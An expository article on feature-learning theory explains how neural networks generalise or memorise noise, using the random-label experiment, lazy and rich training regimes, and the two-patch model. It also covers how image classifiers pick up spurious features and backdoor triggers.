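# Feature learning in neural networks: how networks come to generalise and how they pick up spurious triggers

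## Neural networks that can memorise, and the question of why they generalise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Feature learning is the part of training in which the network's inner layers come to respond to patterns that recur across the examples, such as wheels in photographs of cars. Feature-learning theory is the mathematical study of this process in networks simple enough that a theorist can follow each training step on paper. Its aim is to explain why networks generalise, meaning that they predict well on examples outside the training data, and why they sometimes pick up the wrong patterns.

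Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of neural networks is emerging, but they call present understanding "primitive". They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can write down the network, data, objective and update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step.

### A small image classifier

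Suppose a network has to sort small grey pictures into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each picture consists of two patches, and each patch is a vector, a list of pixel brightnesses. A neuron has a weight vector w of the same length as a patch x. It computes the inner product w·x by multiplying each pixel by the corresponding weight and adding up the results. The inner product measures how well the patch matches the weights. For example, suppose each patch has four pixels (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) and the weight vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). A patch with a bright left side, (1, 0, 1, 0), scores 2, one with a bright right side, (0, 1, 0, 1), scores −2, and a uniform grey patch scores 0. The neuron then applies an activation function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron responds only when the left side is brighter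 overall than the right.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a classifier built this way. It has two groups of neurons, and every neuron reads both patches. The output f(W, x), where W stands for all the weights together, is the average response of the first group minus the average response of the second. A positive output means class +1. (Their activation function also raises the positive part to a power greater than two.)

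Training needs a loss, a number that is large when predictions are bad. For a picture x with label y, Cao and colleagues use log(1 + exp(−y·f(W, x))). The loss is 0.69 when the output is zero, 0.05 when the output is 3 in the right direction, and 3.05 when it is 3 in the wrong direction. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which the average loss rises fastest) and takes a small step the opposite way:

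W ← W − η·∇L(W)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. For this classifier, each step adds to the weights of each neuron in the first group a small multiple of every patch that activates it in pictures labelled +1, and subtracts a small multiple of every such patch in pictures labelled −1. For the second group, the signs are reversed. Pictures that the network already classifies confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing, because the loss is nearly flat there.

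After any number of steps, a weight vector therefore equals its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training patches. That sum can concentrate on a pattern that many pictures share, or spread over details peculiar to individual pictures. The second case is memorisation, where the network fits training examples through details that don't help with new ones. Either can bring the training loss close to zero.

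### The random-label experiment

To test how much ordinary networks can memorise, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR10 with a random one. CIFAR10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They trained several networks on the randomly labelled data with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

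| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

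Chance is 10%, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing useful. Yet they had fitted 50,000 meaningless labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too.

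Memorising 50,000 random ten-way labels is a modest feat by current standards. The labels contain about 166,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of a bit for each weight of the small Inception network. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for its own family of models on random labels. The number of bits per weight varies with the set-up, but in both cases storage grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model.

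The experiment mattered because it challenged the standard explanation of generalisation. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. The bound holds for every function in the class at once and for any source of data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, sum up this guarantee as "what you see is what you get".

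With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and an error of about 90% on new data, so a valid bound must allow a gap of at least 90 points. The run with true labels used the same network and the same number of examples. A bound that depends only on those two things therefore has the same value for both runs, and at best it guarantees a test error below about 90% with true labels. The actual error was 14.25%. Each of the usual capacity measures has the same problem. Rademacher complexity, for instance, is the average success of a class at matching random ±1 labels, so it is near its maximum for a class that can match nearly all of them. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general test, under which a measure that is equal on true and randomised labels cannot explain generalisation.

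Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment also rules out the explanation that effective capacity is low because gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class. If training could reach only simple functions, it would have failed on the random labels. Regularisation is not the main explanation either. Switching it off lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, by about 18 points to 59.80%, but this is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

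Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the puzzle was oversold. He agrees that bounds based on capacity alone fail. But other bounds, some of them decades old, depend on the particular function that training returns. One of them limits the error of a function h on new data to

training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and P(h) is a weight that one assigns to each function before seeing the data. If simple functions get high weight, a network that compresses into a small file gets a good guarantee, however many other functions the class contains. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits a network's error on CIFAR10 to 16.6% with 95% confidence, which is surprisingly tight.

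He seems right that this separates the two cases, but it is less clear whether it explains them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, so the argument tacitly depends on which language is chosen. Bounds of this form also certify a compressible function only once training has found one, and don't show why gradient descent on real photographs finds one. Since only the labels differ between the two runs, an answer has to trace how training interacts with the data.

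### The lazy regime

The first theories to follow training in detail did so by means of a simplification. Let W₀ be the random starting weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + (W − W₀)·∇f(W₀, x)

The gradient here is with respect to the weights at their starting values, W₀, and measures how much a small change to each weight would change the output for the picture x. Because W₀ never changes, this list of numbers is a fixed description of x, and training only adjusts how much each number contributes to the output. The model can still be a complicated function of the pixels, but it is linear in the weights, and mathematicians understand linear models well. Training is in the lazy regime when the approximation holds from start to finish.

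In this regime the influence of one picture on another takes a simple form. Define

K(x, x′) = ∇f(W₀, x)·∇f(W₀, x′)

which is large when the same nudges to the weights affect both pictures. Under a squared-error loss and very small steps, each training picture xᵢ pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error yᵢ − f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output for any picture x then changes at the rate

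df(x)/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced K, the neural tangent kernel, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. K generally changes as the weights change, but they proved that, under a common scaling of the weights, it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With so many neurons contributing to the output, each has to change very little.

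Scaling up a model's output can put it in the lazy regime, as increasing its width can. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this works for almost any model if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. The weights then need to move only by order 1/α to fit the labels, which is too little to change the gradients much.

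They also tested whether networks in this regime perform well. On CIFAR10, wide versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training. In the lazy regime they reached 61.7% and 56.7%, below the 84.2% of an older method that uses random features and learns no representation. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the lazy networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training data, so part of the shortfall was a failure of optimisation. A linearised network with a special design has reached 77.4%, which is still far below the ordinarily trained networks. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the common verdict that transfer through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

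### When the representation moves

The alternative is the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, in which the network's internal representation changes to match the data. A network with two neurons is enough to show the difference. Let its output be

f(x) = α·[ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x)]

and start both weight vectors at (0.1, 0.1). There are two training patches of two pixels each: p = (1, 0), with target +1, and q = (0, 1), with target −1. The representation of a patch is the pair of neuron responses. At the start it is (0.1, 0.1) for both patches, so the network cannot tell them apart.

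When α = 1 and the network is trained with small steps on the squared error, the first neuron responds more and more to p and less and less to q, until it ignores q and ends at (1, 0). The second ends at (0, 1). The patch p then has the representation (1, 0) and q has (0, 1), so each neuron has become a detector for one pattern. With α = 100, the same procedure stops almost at once, with the neurons at (0.105, 0.095) and (0.095, 0.105). The two representations have hardly moved, but the outputs are again exactly +1 and −1, because the factor of 100 scales the 0.01 difference between the neurons' responses to each patch up to 1.

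The lazy solution has little disadvantage in two dimensions. A CIFAR10 picture, as Zhang and colleagues cropped it, has 2,352 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any given pattern, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.02. Neurons whose weights stay close to their random starting values therefore respond only faintly to the pattern. *Demystifying Optimization and Generalization of Deep Learning via Feature Learning Theory* (Han and Huang, 2025) presents a theorem by Ba and colleagues that quantifies this disadvantage for a target that depends on the input through a single hidden direction. If the first layer keeps its random weights, the error in high dimensions is at least as large as the whole nonlinear part of the target, however well one fits the output layer. One suitable gradient step on the first layer is enough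 to bring the error below that bound.

Whether a network trains lazily or learns features depends on the scale of its starting weights, its learning rate and its width (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). The border between the two regimes is not always sharp. Jacot and colleagues noted that as layers widen, each hidden neuron changes less, but the neurons' collective change remains significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features that evolve even in the lazy regime. A network may also move between regimes during a single run. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, as a late transition from lazy training to feature learning.

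The random-label puzzle arises in both regimes. As Jacot and colleagues remarked, kernel methods can also fit random labels and yet predict well after training on true ones. The feature-learning regime also raises the question of which patterns the neurons learn to detect, and some of those patterns are unwanted.

A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably after deployment, such as snow in a set of training photographs where most of the wolves stand in snow. A classifier that relies on the snow does well on similar photographs but fails on a wolf in a meadow.

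A backdoor trigger is a pattern that someone plants in some training examples so that the trained model gives a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. The pattern might be a small yellow square on pictures labelled "aeroplane". The model can behave normally on pictures without the square, which makes the tampering hard to notice.

The gradient step for the small classifier has no term that distinguishes legitimate patterns from spurious ones. A wheel, a patch of snow and a yellow square all enter it through their pixels and accompanying label, and weight builds up on whatever recurs with the same label. One calculation might therefore explain both how networks generalise and how they pick up spurious triggers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) takes another approach, analysing spurious patterns with the tangent kernel. To analyse moving neurons, theorists replace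 photographs with artificial data in which every example is a known feature plus fresh noise.

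## What counts as a feature and what counts as noise

### The two-patch model

Cao and colleagues use artificial pictures made of two patches, one containing a pattern and the other random noise. The pattern μ is a list of d pixel values that is the same for every picture. Each picture's label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The pattern patch is y·μ, which is μ itself in class +1 and its negative, with bright and dark swapped, in class −1. The noise patch ξ has d entries, drawn afresh for each picture from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ.

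Here μ is the feature vector, because it recurs across examples, and ξ is the noise. Cao and colleagues also remove any part of ξ that lies along μ, so that the two are exactly perpendicular. This is only a convenience, because in high dimension a random vector is nearly perpendicular to μ anyway, and Han and Huang leave it out.

The squared length of ξ is a sum of d squares that average σ², so its length is close to σ√d. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two lengths:

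SNR = |μ| / (σ√d)

A pattern can be easy to see and still have an SNR below 1. For example, a patch of 100 × 100 pixels has d = 10,000, so noise with σ = 0.01 has length 1. If μ is a shape of 100 pixels, each with brightness 0.05 on a grey background of zero, its length is 0.5 and the SNR is 0.5. Each pixel of the shape is five times as strong as the typical noise in a pixel, but the noise covers a hundred times as many pixels.

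All that noise gives a classifier a second way to fit the training data. Suppose there are n = 100 training pictures, and build a weight vector from their noise alone:

w = Σᵢ yᵢ·ξᵢ / |ξᵢ|²

Let the classifier add up w·x over the two patches and predict the sign of the total. The feature patch contributes nothing, because w is perpendicular to μ. For training picture k, the noise patch gives

w·ξₖ = yₖ + Σᵢ≠ₖ yᵢ·(ξᵢ·ξₖ) / |ξᵢ|²

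In 10,000 dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular. Each of the 99 terms in the last sum is typically about 0.01 in size, and since their signs are random, they add up to only about 0.1. The output is therefore the correct label, give or take 0.1, and the classifier gets all 100 training pictures right. For a new picture, the term yₖ is missing. The output is then only about 0.1 in size and its sign is unrelated to the label, so the classifier is right half the time.

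The weight vector μ also fits all 100 training pictures, so we can't distinguish the two solutions by training accuracy, and it classifies every new picture correctly. With patches of ten pixels, a weight vector would have only ten adjustable numbers, generally too few to match 100 random labels. Cao and colleagues point out that once the dimension d exceeds the number of training pictures n, a function of the noise vectors can fit the training set perfectly.

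### Measuring what a network has learned

A trained network usually lies somewhere between these two solutions. Since gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training patches to the weights, Cao and colleagues can write the weight vector of any neuron, at any step, as

w = w₀ + s·γ·μ/|μ|² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/|ξᵢ|²

where w₀ is the random starting value and s is +1 for neurons in the first group and −1 for those in the second. The number γ measures how far the neuron has learned the feature, and each ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised picture i. Taking the inner product of both sides with μ removes all the noise terms and leaves w·μ = w₀·μ + s·γ, so γ is exactly the change in the neuron's projection on the feature. Similarly, ρᵢ is the change in its projection on ξᵢ, apart from a small error due to the overlaps between noise vectors. If γ is large for some neurons and every ρᵢ is small, the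 network does well on both training and new pictures. If the ρᵢ are large and γ is small everywhere, it does well only on the training pictures.

A network can also learn the feature and fit noise at the same time. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) analyse training a network on pictures altered to mislead it. They use similar projections, raised to a power and summed over the neurons. In a simulation with 20 training pictures, the network correctly classified every altered training picture and 98.5% of unaltered new pictures, but only 17.5% of altered new ones. It had learned μ well enough to classify ordinary pictures, and had fitted the altered training pictures through their noise.

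These measurements require knowing μ and every ξᵢ, which is impossible for photographs. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) therefore add the noise themselves, so that they know what it is. They surround each training image with a frame of random pixels, train a model, then show it the frame with the image blanked out. The frame is independent of the label, so if the model gives the right label more often than chance, it must have memorised the frame.

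For models that are linear in fixed features, including those in the lazy regime, they also derive a limit on this effect. The covariance between the true label and the model's output on the frame alone is at most

a·√R·s_y

where R is the mean squared error on new data, s_y is the standard deviation of the labels, and a measures how similar the frame alone is to the full picture in the model's features. The reasoning is simple. If a model would have predicted a picture correctly without training on it, adding that picture to the training set barely changes the model, so it stores little about the frame.

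### Borderline cases

In the two-patch model, a pattern appears either in every image or in exactly one, but real patterns fall in between. If a watermark appears on a single training image, it is part of that image's noise, and any weight the network places on it counts towards that image's ρᵢ. If it appears on 500 images of the same class, gradient descent adds 500 contributions in the same direction, and the watermark is a feature.

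The second case has occurred in ImageNet, where many images of cartons carry watermarks in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a standard image network, uses these watermarks to predict "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that they affect many other classes too, and that every network in the study was sensitive to them.

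If the 500 watermarked images were spread evenly over all the classes, the watermark would still recur, but it would not help predict the label. It would be a feature vector in the broad sense, but the contributions from different classes would tend to cancel.

The single watermark is more harmful than it appears in the model. Gaussian noise never repeats, so memorising it affects almost nothing else, but anyone can put the same watermark on a new image. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested this by adding a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They counted how many test images became noticeably more likely to be assigned to that class when the pattern was added. With a strong pattern of random pixels, the count rose significantly after only one to three marked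 training images. Yang and colleagues also describe a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which then rated any face on pink as more likely to be his. So there is no obvious number of repetitions at which noise becomes a feature.

Near-duplicates break a different assumption, that the noise vectors of different pictures are almost perpendicular. Two shots of the same dog taken a second apart have almost identical backgrounds, so their noise vectors are almost parallel. If both are in the training set, they act much like one picture with double weight, and how the memorisation is split between their two ρᵢ is close to arbitrary. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can classify the test picture correctly from memory. Test accuracy then overstates how well the network generalises, because the test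 picture was not drawn independently of the training set.

A mislabelled picture still contains the true feature. Suppose a picture shows the pattern +μ but its recorded label is −1. The better the network has learned μ, the more strongly it predicts +1, so it can fit the recorded label only by memorising the picture's noise until the noise contributes more to the output than the feature does. Han and Huang present a theorem about training sets in which a share τ of the labels is wrong. When n·SNR² is of constant order, training first reaches a stage where the network's predictions match the labels of all the correctly labelled pictures and none of the mislabelled ones. At that point it makes almost no errors on new pictures if d is much larger than n. Later it also fits most or all of the mislabelled pictures, and its error on new pictures is then at least τ/2.

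Features are hardest to distinguish from noise when they are rare. In a training set of 10,000 dog photographs with three otterhounds, the shaggy coat is a useful pattern because other otterhounds have it, but three pictures give it little more influence on training than ordinary noise. If there is only one otterhound, nothing in the training set separates the coat from the lawn behind it, and both end up in the same noise term ξᵢ. Memorising that picture might then help the network recognise the next otterhound. Bombari and Mondelli cite earlier work that found memorisation can help in this way when the data contain many rare types of example.

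The more often a pattern recurs in the training set, the more signal gradient descent has for learning it, but learning it helps on new data only if the pattern recurs there too. The two frequencies match in the two-patch model but can differ in real data.

### Core and spurious features

The watermark and the cardboard flaps both recur in pictures of cartons, so we can't tell them apart by recurrence. Only the flaps still indicate a carton outside the training set.

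Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add the distinction between core and spurious features to the two-patch model. Their feature patch is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, v₁ and v₂, each multiplied by the label. The sign of v₁ is wrong with probability α, and the sign of v₂ is wrong with probability β. The data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. The core feature is v₁, because α is the same in every environment, and v₂ is spurious, because β varies. Each neuron now has a coefficient for v₁ and another for v₂, as well as the noise coefficients ρᵢ.

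In one example, α is 0.25, and β is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. The core feature v₁ therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the spurious feature v₂ agrees 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. This shows that a spurious feature can predict the label better than a core feature during training. But in a new environment where β is 0.9, a classifier that relied on v₂ would be right only 10% of the time, while one that relied on v₁ would still be right 75% of the time.

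A test set drawn from the same source as the training data exposes memorised noise but misses spurious features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape.

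Nothing in the original pictures made location the wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations. The intended solution also depends on where people will use the model. Snow may be a dependable sign of a wolf for a detector used only in a snowy park.

Researchers can test for a suspect pattern directly when they can label it. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of water birds and land birds, most of them against a matching background. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) treat the bird as the core part of the picture and the background as spurious. They divide each class into a majority whose background matches the label and a minority whose background doesn't, and judge a model by its accuracy on whichever of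 the four groups it classifies least accurately.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and includes ease of learning in its own. It seems better to leave ease of learning out of the definition, because theory should explain whether networks learn spurious features more easily than core ones.

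### Other meanings of "feature"

In the two-patch model, a feature is a direction in the space of inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They scale f to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the memorisation coefficients.) Some work on backdoors uses yes-or-no features and measures their strength separately.

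The two meanings overlap. In the two-patch model, projecting the sum of the patches on μ and dividing by |μ|² gives y, so this function has the highest possible usefulness, 1. The classifier built from noise has a usefulness of 0. It matches the training labels almost perfectly, but Ilyas and colleagues average over the whole source of data, where its outputs are unrelated to the label. Their definition is broader in that it includes properties like furriness, which don't correspond to any single arrangement of pixels. It also covers patterns that people can't see.

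Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this by slightly changing the pixels of training images so that an existing network assigned each image to a different class, then relabelling it with that class. Every image looked mislabelled to a person, yet new networks trained on these images did well on ordinary test images. The changes must therefore have contained recurring patterns that predict the label, so the images were not mislabelled in the sense of the borderline case above. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes such "data features" from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

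Researchers who study the insides of trained models use "feature" in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations (the numbers that its inner layers compute) that corresponds to a human concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that are called features, from single neurons to parts of circuits. The meaning of "feature vector" also varies. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a direction in a layer's activations, while Bombari and Mondelli use it for the full list of numbers that represents an input.

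"Feature" can mean a pattern in the data, which exists before any training, or a direction in the activations of one particular trained model. In the ImageNet case, the watermark is a feature in the first sense, and the units that respond to Chinese characters are features in the second. *Mark My Words* reports that leaving out the most watermark-sensitive units, without changing the images, made fine-tuned networks rely less on the watermarks, with no significant loss of performance.

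*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) says that theorists often define feature learning as a change in the neural tangent kernel during training. Because this definition doesn't refer to any particular pattern, a network that memorises noise also counts as learning features if its kernel changes.

The most confusing term is "spurious", which some papers apply to noise. Li and Li measure "spurious feature learning" by projecting the weights on the random noise of individual training pictures, and Bombari and Mondelli likewise call their random frames spurious features. Neither pattern recurs, so both are noise in the sense of the two-patch model. Li and Li give the uninformative background of a photograph as an example of noise, but the backgrounds in Waterbirds are the standard example of a spurious feature because they recur with the label.

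Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models on Waterbirds made fewer errors on average but more on the worst group, water birds photographed against land. Bombari and Mondelli's bound, by which memorisation of "spurious features" weakens as a model generalises better, might suggest instead that a more accurate model relies less on misleading backgrounds.

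## Why training picks up a shared feature before it memorises noise

The coefficient γ measures how much of the feature μ a neuron has picked up, and each ρᵢ measures how much of the noise in picture i it has picked up. All of these coefficients start at zero. Cao and colleagues predict which ones end up large by working out how fast each one grows.

### What one training step does

Let each of the two groups contain m neurons. Their activation function turns a positive input z into z^q, where q is greater than 2, and a negative input into zero. Its slope at a positive z is therefore q·z^(q−1). The loss gives picture i the weight

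gᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ·f(W, xᵢ)))

which is 1/2 while the network's output is still near zero, and falls towards zero once the network classifies the picture confidently and correctly.

Take a neuron in the first group whose random weights happen to start with a positive w·μ. One step of gradient descent changes its coefficients as follows:

γ ← γ + (η/nm) · |μ|² · q(w·μ)^(q−1) · Σᵢ gᵢ

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + (η/nm) · |ξᵢ|² · q(w·ξᵢ)^(q−1) · gᵢ

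The rule for γ sums over all pictures labelled +1, because each of them contains μ. With 1,000 training pictures, about 500 add to γ in each step. The rule for ρᵢ applies when picture i is labelled +1 and its noise activates the neuron. Only picture i contains ξᵢ, so ρᵢ gets a single contribution in each step.

Pictures labelled −1 contain −μ, which does not activate this neuron. They do activate the first-group neurons that started with a negative w·μ, and they raise γ in those neurons too, because the step subtracts a multiple of −μ. So as long as the labels are right, no picture lowers γ. But the neurons that started with a negative w·μ stall once it reaches about 0. The neurons that become detectors for μ are the ones whose random initial weights already gave a positive w·μ.

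When the SNR is below 1, the noise also has an advantage, because ξᵢ is longer than μ. Random weights respond more strongly to longer vectors, so the response to ξᵢ starts out larger. It also grows more in each step, through the factor |ξᵢ|². Whether 500 small contributions outweigh a single large one depends on how these effects combine over many steps.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Early in training every gᵢ is about 1/2. Write a for the neuron's response to the feature, w·μ, which differs from γ only by its starting value. Each step then raises a by

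k·a^(q−1), where k = ηq|μ|²/4m

For q = 3 the increase is proportional to a², so doubling the response quadruples its growth. A quantity that grows like this stays close to its starting value for a long time and then shoots up. If we treat the small steps as continuous time, 1/a falls at the constant rate k, and a would become infinite at time 1/(k·a₀), where a₀ is its starting value. For general q the time is

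1 / ((q−2)·k·a₀^(q−2))

In the real network, a levels off because the weights gᵢ shrink once the outputs are large. But this time, called the escape time, is still roughly when the response leaves its starting scale.

The response to one picture's noise, b = w·ξᵢ, follows the same equation with the rate ηqσ²d/2nm. To compare the two, we need the starting values. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ₀, their inner product with a fixed vector is typically σ₀ times its length, so a starts near σ₀|μ| and b near σ₀σ√d. Substituting these gives

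T(feature) ∝ m / (η · σ₀^(q−2) · |μ|^q)

T(noise) ∝ n·m / (η · σ₀^(q−2) · (σ√d)^q)

The width, the learning rate and the initial scale cancel when we divide one by the other:

T(noise) / T(feature) ∝ n · |μ|^q / (σ√d)^q = n·SNR^q

If n·SNR^q is large, the network's response to the feature grows large while its responses to the noise are still tiny, and if n·SNR^q is small, the noise responses grow large first. For q = 3 and n = 1,000, an SNR of 0.2 gives 1,000 × 0.008 = 8, and an SNR of 0.05 gives 1,000 × 0.000125 = 0.125. The table shows both cases for noise vectors of length 1 and σ₀ = 0.05, with time in units of m/(ηq).

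| | SNR = 0.2 | SNR = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| n·SNR³ | 8 | 0.125 |
| Response to the feature at the start | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Response to one picture's noise at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Escape time of the feature | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| Escape time of the noise | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Feature response when the faster one reaches 1 | 1 | 0.0027 |
| Noise response when the faster one reaches 1 | 0.066 | 1 |

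With an SNR of 0.2, the neuron initially responds five times as strongly to the noise as to the feature, but by the time the feature response reaches 1, it is fifteen times as large as the noise response. With an SNR of 0.05, the feature response has barely changed when the noise response reaches 1.

The formula n·SNR^q drops constants and logarithms. In the table the escape times differ by factors of 4 and 16, not 8 and 8, because only half the pictures activate a given neuron through the feature. The proof's condition for learning the feature is much stricter. For q = 3 it includes a factor of 4,096 and several logarithms, so a value of 8 would not satisfy it. The formula is more useful for showing how the amount of data trades off against SNR. The critical SNR is about n^(−1/q), which for q = 3 is 0.1 with 1,000 pictures and 0.01 with a million. At q = 3, a feature half as strong therefore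 needs eight times as much data.

### Benign and harmful overfitting

Cao and colleagues formalise this comparison in two theorems. Both hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d, provided the dimension is extremely high (of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3).

In the benign case, where n·SNR^q is above the threshold, gradient descent can bring the training loss below any chosen level ε, and the test loss is then at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Each group contains a neuron whose γ has reached constant size, while every ρᵢ remains at about σ₀σ√d, the scale of the network's random initial response to noise.

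When n·SNR^q is below the threshold, overfitting is harmful. Gradient descent again brings the training loss below ε, but the test loss stays at a constant level however small ε is. For every training picture, some neuron has a ρᵢ of constant size, while γ stays near its initial scale σ₀|μ| in every neuron. Neither theorem applies in the narrow band between the two cases.

The proof has two stages. The first compares escape times, while the weights gᵢ stay roughly constant. It ends when the faster coefficient reaches constant size. In the benign case the noise coefficients are still tiny then, but they could catch up because training may have to continue for a long time to reach a loss of ε.

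To rule this out, Cao and colleagues compare the network with a reference set of weights W*, made from the initial weights by adding a large multiple of μ to every first-group neuron and subtracting it from every second-group one. They show that each step in the second stage reduces the squared distance to W* by at least

η·((2q−1)·L − ε)

where L is the current training loss. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so there is a ceiling on the sum of the training losses over the whole stage. It follows that the average loss eventually drops below ε. The noise coefficients also have a ceiling, because picture i adds to its ρᵢ in proportion to gᵢ, and gᵢ is never larger than the loss on that picture. Under the conditions of the theorem, the bound on the noise coefficients at most doubles during the second stage.

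A new picture contains the same feature patch as the training pictures of its class, and the network barely responds to the new picture's noise, so its loss on the new picture is close to its loss on those training pictures. This guarantee is much stronger than the bounds of classical learning theory, which typically shrink like 1/√n for n training examples, because it relies on how this particular training run behaves and doesn't have to hold for every function the network could represent.

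"Overfitting" is a slightly misleading term here, because in the benign case the network drives the training loss to zero while memorising almost nothing. The labels are clean, so the feature accounts for all of them. The theorem explains why a network able to memorise its training data hardly does so, but it leaves open whether heavy memorisation is compatible with good predictions.

This model may also explain what happened in the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose we keep the 1,000 pictures with an SNR of 0.2 but assign their labels at random. About 500 pictures contain +μ, and roughly half of those are now labelled +1 and half −1. Those labelled +1 raise the γ of a first-group neuron and those labelled −1 lower it, which leaves a typical surplus of about 22 pictures instead of 500. The feature's escape time therefore rises from 10,000 to more than 200,000. The noise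 still escapes at 40,000, because each picture's noise is paired with only one label, whether or not that label is correct. So the network memorises, and it starts to fit its data about four times later than it would with true labels. Zhang and colleagues saw a similarly modest slowdown, though their networks were far more complicated than this one.

### Flipped labels

Real training sets usually contain some wrong labels, and a network that has learned μ can fit those pictures only by memorising their noise.

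Flipped labels also interfere with learning the feature. The sum Σᵢ gᵢ in the rule for γ becomes the sum over correctly labelled pictures minus the sum over flipped ones. The second sum can be larger even when only 10% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the network relies on the feature alone and gives every picture an output of 3 in the direction of its true class. A correctly labelled picture then has gᵢ ≈ 0.05 and a flipped one has gᵢ ≈ 0.95. Among 100 pictures, the 90 correct ones contribute about 4.3 and the 10 flipped ones about −9.5, so γ would shrink.

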